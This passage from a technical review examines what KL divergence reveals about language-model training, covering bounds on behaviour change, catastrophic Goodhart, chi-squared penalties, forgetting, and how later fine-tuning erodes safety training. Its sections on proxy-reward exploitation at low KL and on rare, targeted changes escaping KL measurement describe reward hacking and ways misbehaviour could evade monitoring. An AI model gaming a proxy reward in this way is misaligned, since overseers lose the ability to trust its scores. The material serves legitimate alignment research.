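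This is evidence against a single KL limit for all sizes, but weaker evidence about the effect of size itself. The safe KL didn't rise or fall consistently as the models grew, and each setting had only one training run, although the middle-sized policy failed at all six strengths of the bonus for randomness. The reward models may also have differed, because Çağatan and Akgün describe a standard procedure in which the reward model starts from the supervised policy, which would give each size its own reward model with its own flaws. The bonus also encourages improbable answers, so two policies could reach the same KL through different changes. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train every size against the same reward model, repeat each run with several seeds, and compare checkpoints at equal KL.

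## What a KL value guarantees about behaviour and what it leaves open

Policies at the same KL can behave very differently, as Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation models did. KL limits how far a policy's behaviour can have changed, but this limit is loose at the values preference training usually reaches.

### The least KL that a change in behaviour requires

Suppose that a behaviour, such as refusing a request, appears in a share q of the initial policy's answers and a share p of the trained policy's. Whatever else training has changed,

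sequence KL ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is the KL for a choice with only two outcomes, as in the two-answer example. The proof starts by dividing all possible answers into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Sequence KL is then the KL between the two-way splits plus the average KL within the two groups, which can't be negative. This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never increases KL. The bound also holds when p and q are averages over many prompts. Mroueh uses the same inequality to prove the upper bound for best-of-n.

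For a behaviour to go from 1% to 50% of answers, KL must be at least 1.6 nats, so a model with a measured KL of 1 nat can't have made that shift. The next table gives the highest share of answers a behaviour can reach at three values of KL.

| Initial share | At 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |

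A KL divergence of 9.2 nats is enough to make an answer certain when the initial policy gave it only once in 10,000 times. Many reinforcement learning runs reach tens of nats, where the bound rules out very little.

The bound also requires an estimate of q, which is hard to get for rare behaviours. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 answers from the initial policy, its true rate could still be about 0.3%. Raising that rate to 100% takes 5.8 nats.

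A policy can lose a behaviour at a much lower KL than it needs to gain one. When p is zero, the bound becomes log(1/(1 − q)). A model that expresses doubt in 5% of its answers could stop entirely at a KL of 0.05 nats, but expressing doubt in 95% of them would require at least 2.65 nats.

At very low KL, Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh applies to bounded rewards, gives a simpler and more useful limit. No behaviour's rate can change by more than √(KL/2), even if nobody has tested for that behaviour. The limit is 5 percentage points at 0.005 nats and reaches 100 points at 2 nats, where it is no longer informative.

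### Rare behaviours

A behaviour can become thousands of times more common with little effect on KL. Raising its frequency from one answer in a million to one in 100 requires a KL of only 0.08 nats. Each of these answers has a log-ratio of 9.2 nats, but KL is an average over the trained policy's answers, and only 1% of them show the behaviour. A service that gives a million answers a day would go from about one such answer a day to 10,000.

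Raising a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 50% requires about 20 times as much KL as raising it from one in a million to 1%, although it makes the behaviour only 50 times as common, compared with 10,000 times for the rarer one. If the rare behaviour is dangerous and the common one is a matter of tone, the less serious change has the larger KL. Gao and colleagues warned that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations could substantially change the behavior" of a policy.

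### Changes on a few prompts

Averaging KL over prompts can make a severe change on rare prompts almost invisible. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers to one prompt in 10,000, and training makes it misbehave on that prompt almost every time. KL on that prompt is 6.9 nats, but this adds only 0.0007 nats to the average. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, even the more precise estimate of KL had a standard deviation of 0.11 nats, about 160 times as large.

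Recording KL separately for each prompt would expose the change if the test set included an affected prompt, but a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none. Researchers who suspect that a particular kind of request is affected can measure KL on prompts of that kind.

### Harmless changes

Small changes in style can add up to a large KL. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good wordings at every token, and training moves each choice from 50/50 to 60/40. Each choice adds 0.02 nats, so a 500-token answer has a KL of 10 nats.

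Equal KL from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may represent different amounts of useful change, because supervised training seems to produce many changes that are irrelevant to the task. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics with their initial models and found consistently lower KL after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning quickly changed the use of words that direct an argument, such as "But" and "So", while supervised training also changed many tokens unrelated to the task. *Sparse but Critical* likewise found that supervised training changed far more token positions than reinforcement learning did, and that these changes were spread throughout the answer.

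It can be hard to tell from the text which changes are harmless. *Sparse but Critical* inserted the base model's token choices into the trained model's answers. An average of 29 substitutions per answer, about 5% of the tokens, reduced accuracy on 2024 competition problems from 25.5% to about 8%. Most of the substitutes were plausible, and many meant the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced.

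### Narrower answers and new answers

As in the two-answer example, KL from the initial policy is the difference between two terms:

KL = average surprisal of the trained policy's answers under π0 − entropy of π.

KL from the initial policy is zero before training. It can then grow because the trained policy gives answers that are less probable under the initial policy, or because its answers become less varied.

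Suppose an initial policy has 100 common answers, which share 99% of the probability equally, and 100 unusual ones, which share the other 1%. One trained policy always gives the same common answer. Another gives only the unusual answers, each equally often.

| Policy | Average surprisal under π0 | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| One common answer | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
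| Only unusual answers | 9.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Both trained policies have a KL of 4.6 nats. The first has lost all variety in its answers but produces nothing new. The second is almost as varied as the initial policy but no longer produces any of that policy's usual answers. Researchers can report the two terms of the KL separately without extra computation, because measuring KL already requires the log-probabilities of each answer under both models.

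Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this split to study why preference training makes answers less varied. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the initial policy gives both equally often. With a KL penalty coefficient λ of 0.1, the best policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, because the training objective raises the raters' 4-to-1 odds to the power 1/λ, which is 10. The KL of this policy is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a policy can have a low KL and still almost never give the minority's answer.

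Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. This is misleading in one respect, because the penalty rewards entropy, and without the penalty the best policy would give the majority's answer every time. The loss of variety comes from a small λ. At λ = 1, the same formula gives an 80/20 split, but raising λ also pulls the policy towards the initial one.

The method avoids this trade-off by weighting the two terms separately. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the version trained with DPO often repeated the same name and family relationship when asked for short stories about a doctor and a family member. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some with non-words. Giving entropy more weight during training increased variety with much less damage to the text.

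### High proxy reward at almost no KL

Keeping KL low doesn't guarantee that an increase in proxy reward reflects better behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, meaning those where the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the initial policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive KL, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL from the initial policy below that value.

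The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let s be the share of the initial policy's answers with a reward above it.
2. Raise this share to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Multiply the probabilities of all answers above the threshold by the same factor, and scale down the others together.
3. Each answer above the threshold earns more than t, so for large t the average reward rises by about c or more.
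4. Because the probabilities change by only two factors, the sequence KL equals the two-outcome formula exactly. For large t, it is at most about (c/t) × log(1/s).
5. With heavy tails, log(1/s) grows more slowly than t. Raising the threshold therefore brings KL towards zero, while the gain stays at c or more.

The next table applies this construction with c = 10 to two invented reward distributions. The probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the other.

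| Threshold t | New share above t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed because of its errors and the true value of answers is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy must have almost the same average true value. Its proxy reward can still be very large. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

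Weakening the KL penalty provably raises the average true value without limit if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, but without it, light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of true value aren't enough. In a counterexample from the paper, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of the average and are zero for all other answers. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from near-average answers with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in true value.

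To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. Rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. The results for Starling on random tokens were unclear but consistent with a light tail.

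They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy giving it just 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from that model. The policy would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, so exploiting the sequence wasn't worthwhile. A policy with the same KL could instead always give answers whose reward is in the top 1 in 600,000 of the Llama model's answers.

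A light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them, and the evidence comes from only two reward models and a tiny fraction of possible sequences. If the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were also light-tailed, something other than heavy-tailed errors must explain why gold reward rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on the true value, so that answers with large errors also tended to be worse.

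The theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to both grow large. They worry more about training to a fixed KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy held at that KL could still raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme while the rest of its answers got worse.

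A bounded reward rules out the problem. Rewards for correct final answers are already bounded, but imposing a bound in other tasks can distort the objective. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### Where in an answer the KL lies

Sequence KL is a sum over tokens, so researchers can also measure how much each part of an answer contributes to it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the pre-trained versions on a fixed set of answers to 330 harmful requests, computing the KL between the two next-token distributions at each position. In both families, the KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

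The chat models' own replies to these requests began with a stock refusal, such as "I cannot", about 96% of the time. If the pre-trained model had begun this way 1% of the time, the change in the opening alone would require 4.3 nats of KL divergence.

The per-token values don't add up to KL from the initial policy, because another model wrote the fixed answers and the chat models would rarely produce them. The comparison with a pre-trained model also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues therefore show where the models' predictions differ along those answers, but don't measure how much KL preference training added at each position.

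*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the pattern. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest with confidence, so training has little to correct there and most of the gradient comes from the first few tokens. The derivation covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO at the start of training, and it relies on an assumption about how confidently the base model continues a text.

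*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) measured KL from the base model in models trained to reason about safety before they answer. KL stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final reply on safety data, but stayed low on general data.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows that where KL occurs in a response also depends on the reference model. The trained model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. Its KL from an unaligned version that also delays its decision was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Its KL from the base model, which starts answering at once, was high from the first token to the last, but much of this reflects the change of format.

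*Sparse but Critical* found that the divergence is concentrated early in an answer and, in mathematics, also rises slightly near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers varied widely, with large changes at scattered positions throughout. A plot of KL by position can therefore distinguish a model that has mainly changed how it opens an answer from one with the same total KL that has mainly changed how it reasons.

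### Chi-squared divergence

Some researchers have proposed penalising a different divergence, most often chi-squared:

χ² = average of π(y|x)/π0(y|x), over answers y sampled from π, minus 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which reduces the effect of very large values. Chi-squared is never smaller than KL. For small changes it is about twice as large, so the choice between them hardly matters there.

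Chi-squared limits how unreliable a reward model can become as the policy moves. The average error on the trained policy's answers equals the average, over the initial policy's answers, of the error times π/π0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

size of the average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under π0.

A policy that raises one behaviour from 1% to 50%, and changes nothing else, has a χ² of 24. Its average reward error is therefore at most about five times the root-mean-square error on the initial policy's answers. KL gives no comparable guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed. The policy with a threshold of 1,000 in the example above has a KL of 0.15 nats but a χ² of about 100,000.

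Huang, Zhan and colleagues use this property to modify DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). They add the ratio itself to the log-ratio in DPO's loss, which amounts to penalising KL and chi-squared together. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty with weight λ lets the best policy multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/λ). With the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/λ. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

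Huang and colleagues prove that their method can match any policy whose answers the preference data covers well, a guarantee that DPO lacks. But the numerical comparison exaggerates the difference, because the same λ restrains a policy more when it multiplies a larger penalty. A KL penalty with a higher λ would also keep the ratios small, although Huang and colleagues give an example where no λ makes DPO perform as well as their method.

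In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a similar recommendation for reinforcement learning in general. They assume that proxy and true reward are correlated under the initial policy and prove that a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They compare how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there, not just which actions it chooses in a given situation. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and preference training, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL penalty and often led to higher true reward.

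### What other divergences would cost as a measure of training

A divergence that works well as a penalty may still measure training strength poorly. The next table gives the values of three divergences for the changes described earlier. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any behaviour, so it lies between 0 and 1.

| Change | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
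| A behaviour goes from 1% to 50% | 1.6 | 24 | 0.49 |
| A behaviour goes from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Misbehaviour goes from 0.1% to near-certain on one prompt in 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Wording shifts from 50/50 to 60/40 at each of 500 tokens | 10 | 330 million | 0.98 |

Chi-squared (χ²) is far more sensitive than KL to rare behaviours and to changes on a few prompts. But it exaggerates harmless changes of style even more than KL, because probability ratios multiply from token to token while KL adds up. Two models with the same change per token but different answer lengths could differ in χ² by a factor of millions.

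Chi-squared is also hard to estimate. It is always at least e^KL − 1, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and 5 × 10²¹ at 50 nats. A few answers with enormous ratios can supply most of the average, so a sample of several hundred answers could miss nearly all of it. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which is log(1 + χ²), has a scale similar to KL's. It is 4.6 for the rare behaviour and 19.6 for the change of wording. But it is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on the same average.

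Laidlaw and colleagues estimate chi-squared with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so another drawback of their method is that the measurement depends on how well that network trains. For a single answer from a language model, researchers can compute the ratio of the two models' probabilities directly. A discriminator is more useful for agents in environments where the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown.

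Total variation is easier to estimate. It equals the average, over the trained policy's answers, of 1 − π0/π, counting negative values as zero. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so no single answer can dominate the average. But on long answers total variation soon approaches its maximum, so moderate and heavy training give nearly the same value.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same drawback. It cannot exceed 0.69 nats, which limits the influence of extreme values and so helped *Sparse but Critical* compare single tokens. But if computed over whole answers, it would soon reach that ceiling.

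How easy a divergence is to optimise matters when it is used as a training penalty, but not when it is only used to measure a policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a broad family of divergences and gives an explicit formula for the best policy under KL in either direction, Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the combination of KL and chi-squared. The formula doesn't cover total variation or chi-squared alone, but researchers can still measure either one on a policy trained with any objective.

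For best-of-n, Mroueh derives upper bounds on several divergences that depend only on n. For chi-squared the bound is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

| n | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.99 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 0.9998 |

These values can't be used to convert between KL and χ² for other policies. When the bounds are exact, best-of-n with a χ² of 100 has a KL of about 4.3 nats, while the policy with the rare behaviour has the same χ² at a KL of 0.08 nats. To plot an old training run against a new measure, researchers would need the log-probabilities of its individual answers, which a published average KL doesn't provide.

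## How well KL predicts forgetting and loss of safety training

Training a language model for one purpose can damage its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether KL predicts how severe the forgetting will be. Most of them studied other kinds of fine-tuning, such as teaching a model chemistry or arithmetic puzzles, rather than preference training. In this section, the initial policy is the model just before that fine-tuning, and it had usually been through preference training already. Several teams also used KL in the opposite direction, D(π0||π). Because of these differences, their KL values are not comparable with those on the reward charts, and their findings apply to preference training only where the same mechanism operates.

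### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, on the same prompts. The GRPO runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The supervised runs used solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers then measured each copy's forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

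Comparing single runs would be misleading, because a run that barely changes the model learns little and forgets little. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores each method kept at each level of new-task accuracy. With reinforcement learning, the old scores barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised training they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Larger models also showed this trade-off, which was similar at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in supervised chemistry training.

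Shenfeld and colleagues then plotted forgetting against D(π0||π), measured on the new task's prompts. For the language models, a quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). They attribute the rest to noise in the estimates, noting that the fit's errors average zero. But that is true of any ordinary least-squares fit of this kind, so it doesn't rule out other causes.

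### The digit-parity experiment

The most precise evidence comes from a tiny three-layer network, because reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to run to completion hundreds of times. Researchers first trained the network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone, accepting any label of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

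Under this rule, many policies are equally accurate but differ in their distance from the initial policy. Suppose that, for an even digit, the initial network outputs each even label 16% of the time and each odd label 4% of the time.

| Labels after training | Accuracy | KL from the initial policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All five even labels, equally often | 100% | 0.22 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 100% | 1.14 |
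| Always 0 | 100% | 1.83 |

The last two rows correspond to the two labellings that Shenfeld and colleagues used for supervised training. They made about 500 measurements per method, counting checkpoints saved during training. When they plotted forgetting against D(π0||π), reinforcement learning and both kinds of supervised training fell on one curve, with an R² of 0.96. Other measures of change did worse:

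| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Opposite-direction KL | 96% |
| KL from the initial policy | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Change in hidden activations | 52–55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

The second row matters most for preference training, because it shows that the usual direction of KL predicted forgetting almost as well.

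A constructed training set gives better evidence that KL is more than a by-product of the choice of algorithm. The team computed the fully correct labelling closest to the initial network, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself, so forgetting depended on the final policy rather than the algorithm that produced it.

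The paper defines the closest labelling by D(π0||π), which is infinite for any policy that never makes an error the initial network sometimes made. KL from the initial policy, D(π||π0), has a finite minimum, which gives the intended labels. These are the initial network's choices with the wrong ones removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to total 100%.

### Why on-policy training stays near the start

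Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. With pass/fail rewards, this pulls it towards the nearest fully correct policy. Let s be the share of the initial policy's answers that are correct. Any policy q that is always correct satisfies

D(q||π0) = log(1/s) + D(q||π0 restricted to its correct answers).

The last term is never negative, so the smallest possible KL is log(1/s). A policy reaches this minimum by keeping only the initial policy's correct answers, in their original proportions. Exponential tilting converges to the same policy as λ approaches zero. Reinforcement learning moves the model toward this policy because correct answers that the model produces more often are also reinforced more often.

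If the initial policy succeeds 25% of the time, the nearest policy that always succeeds has a KL of 1.4 nats from it. Supervised training might instead teach one particular solution that the initial policy would write once in a million attempts. A model that always gave that solution would be just as accurate, but its KL would be 13.8 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the nearest correct policy, but only for a class of policies that neural networks don't generally belong to. They therefore tested the explanation on the chemistry task. Unlike supervised training, GRPO uses the model's own answers and learns from wrong ones, so they added two methods to separate these features. One learned only from the model's own correct answers. The other, SimPO, learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers from elsewhere. In both KL and forgetting,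 the first method behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like supervised training.

SimPO is a direct preference method, so this result is the closest to preference training. It suggests that training on pairs written by other models causes more forgetting than training on the model's own answers. But on-policy training doesn't guarantee a small KL. A learned reward model has no point at which every answer is correct, so a policy can keep earning reward by moving farther from the initial policy, as in Gao and colleagues' runs.

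In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. Removing a KL penalty (λ = 0.05) made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models also forgot much less during supervised training when they wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

These results are somewhat surprising because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises D(π||q), where q is the tilted policy, and this direction of KL tends to make a policy concentrate on some of the target's answers and abandon others. Chen and colleagues simulated this using bell curves to represent old and new knowledge. When the policy was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.64. When the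 policy had two bell curves, reinforcement learning could move one and leave the other almost untouched, while supervised training lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model is probably more like the two-curve policy, but even that policy began to forget under reinforcement learning when the new knowledge was far from anything it already produced.

### Tests on more models and tasks

Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge (the multiple-choice test MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number. They measured forgetting on tasks the models had not been trained on, including two safety tests. Supervised training again caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. After supervised training on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on chat prompts fell from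 41.6% to zero, compared with 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

The team estimated D(π0||π) for the two smallest models, using 100 prompts from each new task. Across both models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. The next table gives the values for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both supervised versions learned only from correct answers, written either by the model itself before training or by a much larger Llama.

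| New task | Training | KL | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Supervised, own answers | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| Instructions | Supervised, larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Instructions | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
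| Countdown | Supervised, own answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | Supervised, larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting on every task, for both models. KL poorly predicted which of the two supervised versions would forget more. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the larger KL forgot less. KL values were also not comparable across tasks. Reinforcement learning on Countdown reached a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points, while supervised training on MMLU reached a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

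Pooling the tasks is a large part of why the correlation is weak. Within each task, the same data give correlations of 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. But each of these is calculated from only six values and mostly reflects the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

The supervised runs on the model's own answers seem to conflict with the digit experiment. Keeping only the correct answers from the initial policy should give a training set very close to that policy, yet the smaller Llama model lost 34.6 points after training on such a set for MMLU. This is probably because training twice on at most five answers per prompt, at a high learning rate, moved the model well beyond the distribution the answers came from. Its measured KL was 39.3. A training set close to the initial policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model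 stays close, so researchers have to measure the model itself.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found even less support for KL as a predictor. They taught models new facts from 5,000 invented news reports or 3,226 biomedical documents. For each combination of model and document set, they took six fine-tuned versions, measured per-token KL on the training documents, and compared it with how much the versions had lost of two older skills.

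| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With six versions, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of these is, so they don't confirm the rule or show that a larger KL protects a model. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, which left less for KL to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news reports cut the Qwen model's mathematics score from 50% to 24%, while fine-tuning on the biomedical documents cut it only to 35%.

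### The choice of prompts

All three teams measured KL on the new task, although forgetting happens on other tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the KL that matters is the one on the old task's prompts. They prove that

loss in average score on the old task ≤ B × √(KL/2),

where B is the range of possible scores and KL is D(π0||π) for whole answers to the old task's prompts. For a pass/fail test, B is 1. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which also holds with the two policies exchanged. KL from the initial policy therefore gives the same guarantee, and researchers who study preference training need not change the direction they use.

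KL on the new task's prompts does not limit how much a model can forget an old task. It can predict forgetting only if KL on the old prompts rises in steady proportion to it. Suppose two runs both have a KL of 5 nats on the new prompts, but one has 0.005 nats on the old prompts and the other has 0.5. The first can lose at most 5 percentage points on a pass/fail test of the old task, while the second could lose up to 50.

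This can explain why the tests disagree. Every run in the digit experiment used the same network, new task and old task, so a given KL on digits probably disturbed the clothing labels by a similar amount each time. Chen and colleagues combined three tasks whose answers differ greatly in form, and the correlation was much weaker across tasks than within them. The explanation fits Padmanabhan and colleagues' results less well, since each of their correlations used only one set of documents. Their fine-tuning methods may have differed in how much they changed responses to old prompts for a given KL on new ones, but six versions are too few to tell. A direct test would measure KL on both new and old prompts for the same runs and compare how well each predicts forgetting.

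Luo and colleagues provide some evidence from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on five tasks in sequence. The next table gives two average scores over the five tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first uses its score on each task just after learning it, and the second uses its scores at the end of training.

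| Training | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| The team's own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly can cause forgetting, though it caused less than supervised training did. Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task fails to prevent forgetting, but their results are more mixed. The penalty reduced forgetting in the larger model and in the 2-billion-parameter model, where it fell from 11.6 to 6.5 points. But the smaller model also learned so much less with the penalty that its final score was lower, at 42.3% against 44.3% without it.

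The paper's own method restricts changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It kept KL on the old prompts much lower than GSPO did, and the model forgot far less. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that lower KL caused the reduction in forgetting, because the method changes how the whole network learns.

### What output KL may miss inside the network

A larger KL on old prompts doesn't always mean more forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by further reinforcement learning. They computed D(π0||π) on benchmarks of older abilities. The version with reinforcement learning had the larger KL but retained more of those abilities.

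The researchers looked for a reason in the network's attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. They replaced the activity of some heads with activity recorded on an altered question, and searched for a small set of heads that would switch the model's answer to match the alteration. The original model relied on 297 heads. The version with reinforcement learning still used about 68% of them, compared with 52% for the version with supervised training. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can change a model's outputs while preserving much of the computation behind its older skills.

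Their evidence for this is indirect, because they identified the heads with chemistry questions, so the overlap reflects how the model handles the new task rather than which skills it might have lost. The experiment also used only one model. The result is still plausible, because a policy can raise its KL by rewording its answers to old questions while keeping them correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the training method with higher KL also changed the model's internal representations more. They compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the relations between paragraphs did not change. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and models trained with supervised learning scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task.

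### Safety training under later fine-tuning

Preference training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this. Sabbaghi and colleagues plotted this loss of safety against per-token KL. They first used GRPO to train Mistral and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 for safety, with 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones to discourage needless refusals. They then fine-tuned these models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. They varied the fine-tuning from gentle to aggressive, using three learning rates, one or two passes through the data, and either full training or LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights.

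The safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models kept more of both. At around 0.3 nats per token, the helpfulness reward had almost collapsed in every model. A second experiment trained Mistral on either GSM8K or general instructions, with 48 settings. Most settings ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, or 6 to 90 nats for a 300-token answer.

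Per-token KL was therefore a useful warning sign for a given model, but the amount of safety lost at a given KL depended on how the model had learned to be safe. FRPO, the team's alternative to GRPO, trains a policy to keep its reward high even after the worst possible change within a chosen KL limit. It does this by giving extra weight to low-reward answers. After fine-tuning on general instructions, models trained with plain GRPO had the highest safety reward while KL was small, but their reward fell below that of the FRPO models as KL grew.

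Mroueh's limit on how far average reward can fall, σ√(2KL), helps explain the difference, because it grows with the spread of rewards, σ. At the same KL, the limit is lower for a model whose answers all have similar safety scores than for one with the same average and a few very bad answers. The FRPO objective is approximately the average reward minus this largest possible fall. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that the formula correctly predicted the best setting for their method, but they used per-token KL in a formula that applies to whole answers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

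FRPO also protected mathematical skill. Models trained with GRPO and FRPO both scored 73% on a mathematics test before they learned to program. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42% and the best FRPO model scored 64.5%. Their programming scores were nearly equal, at 62.5% and 62.4% respectively.

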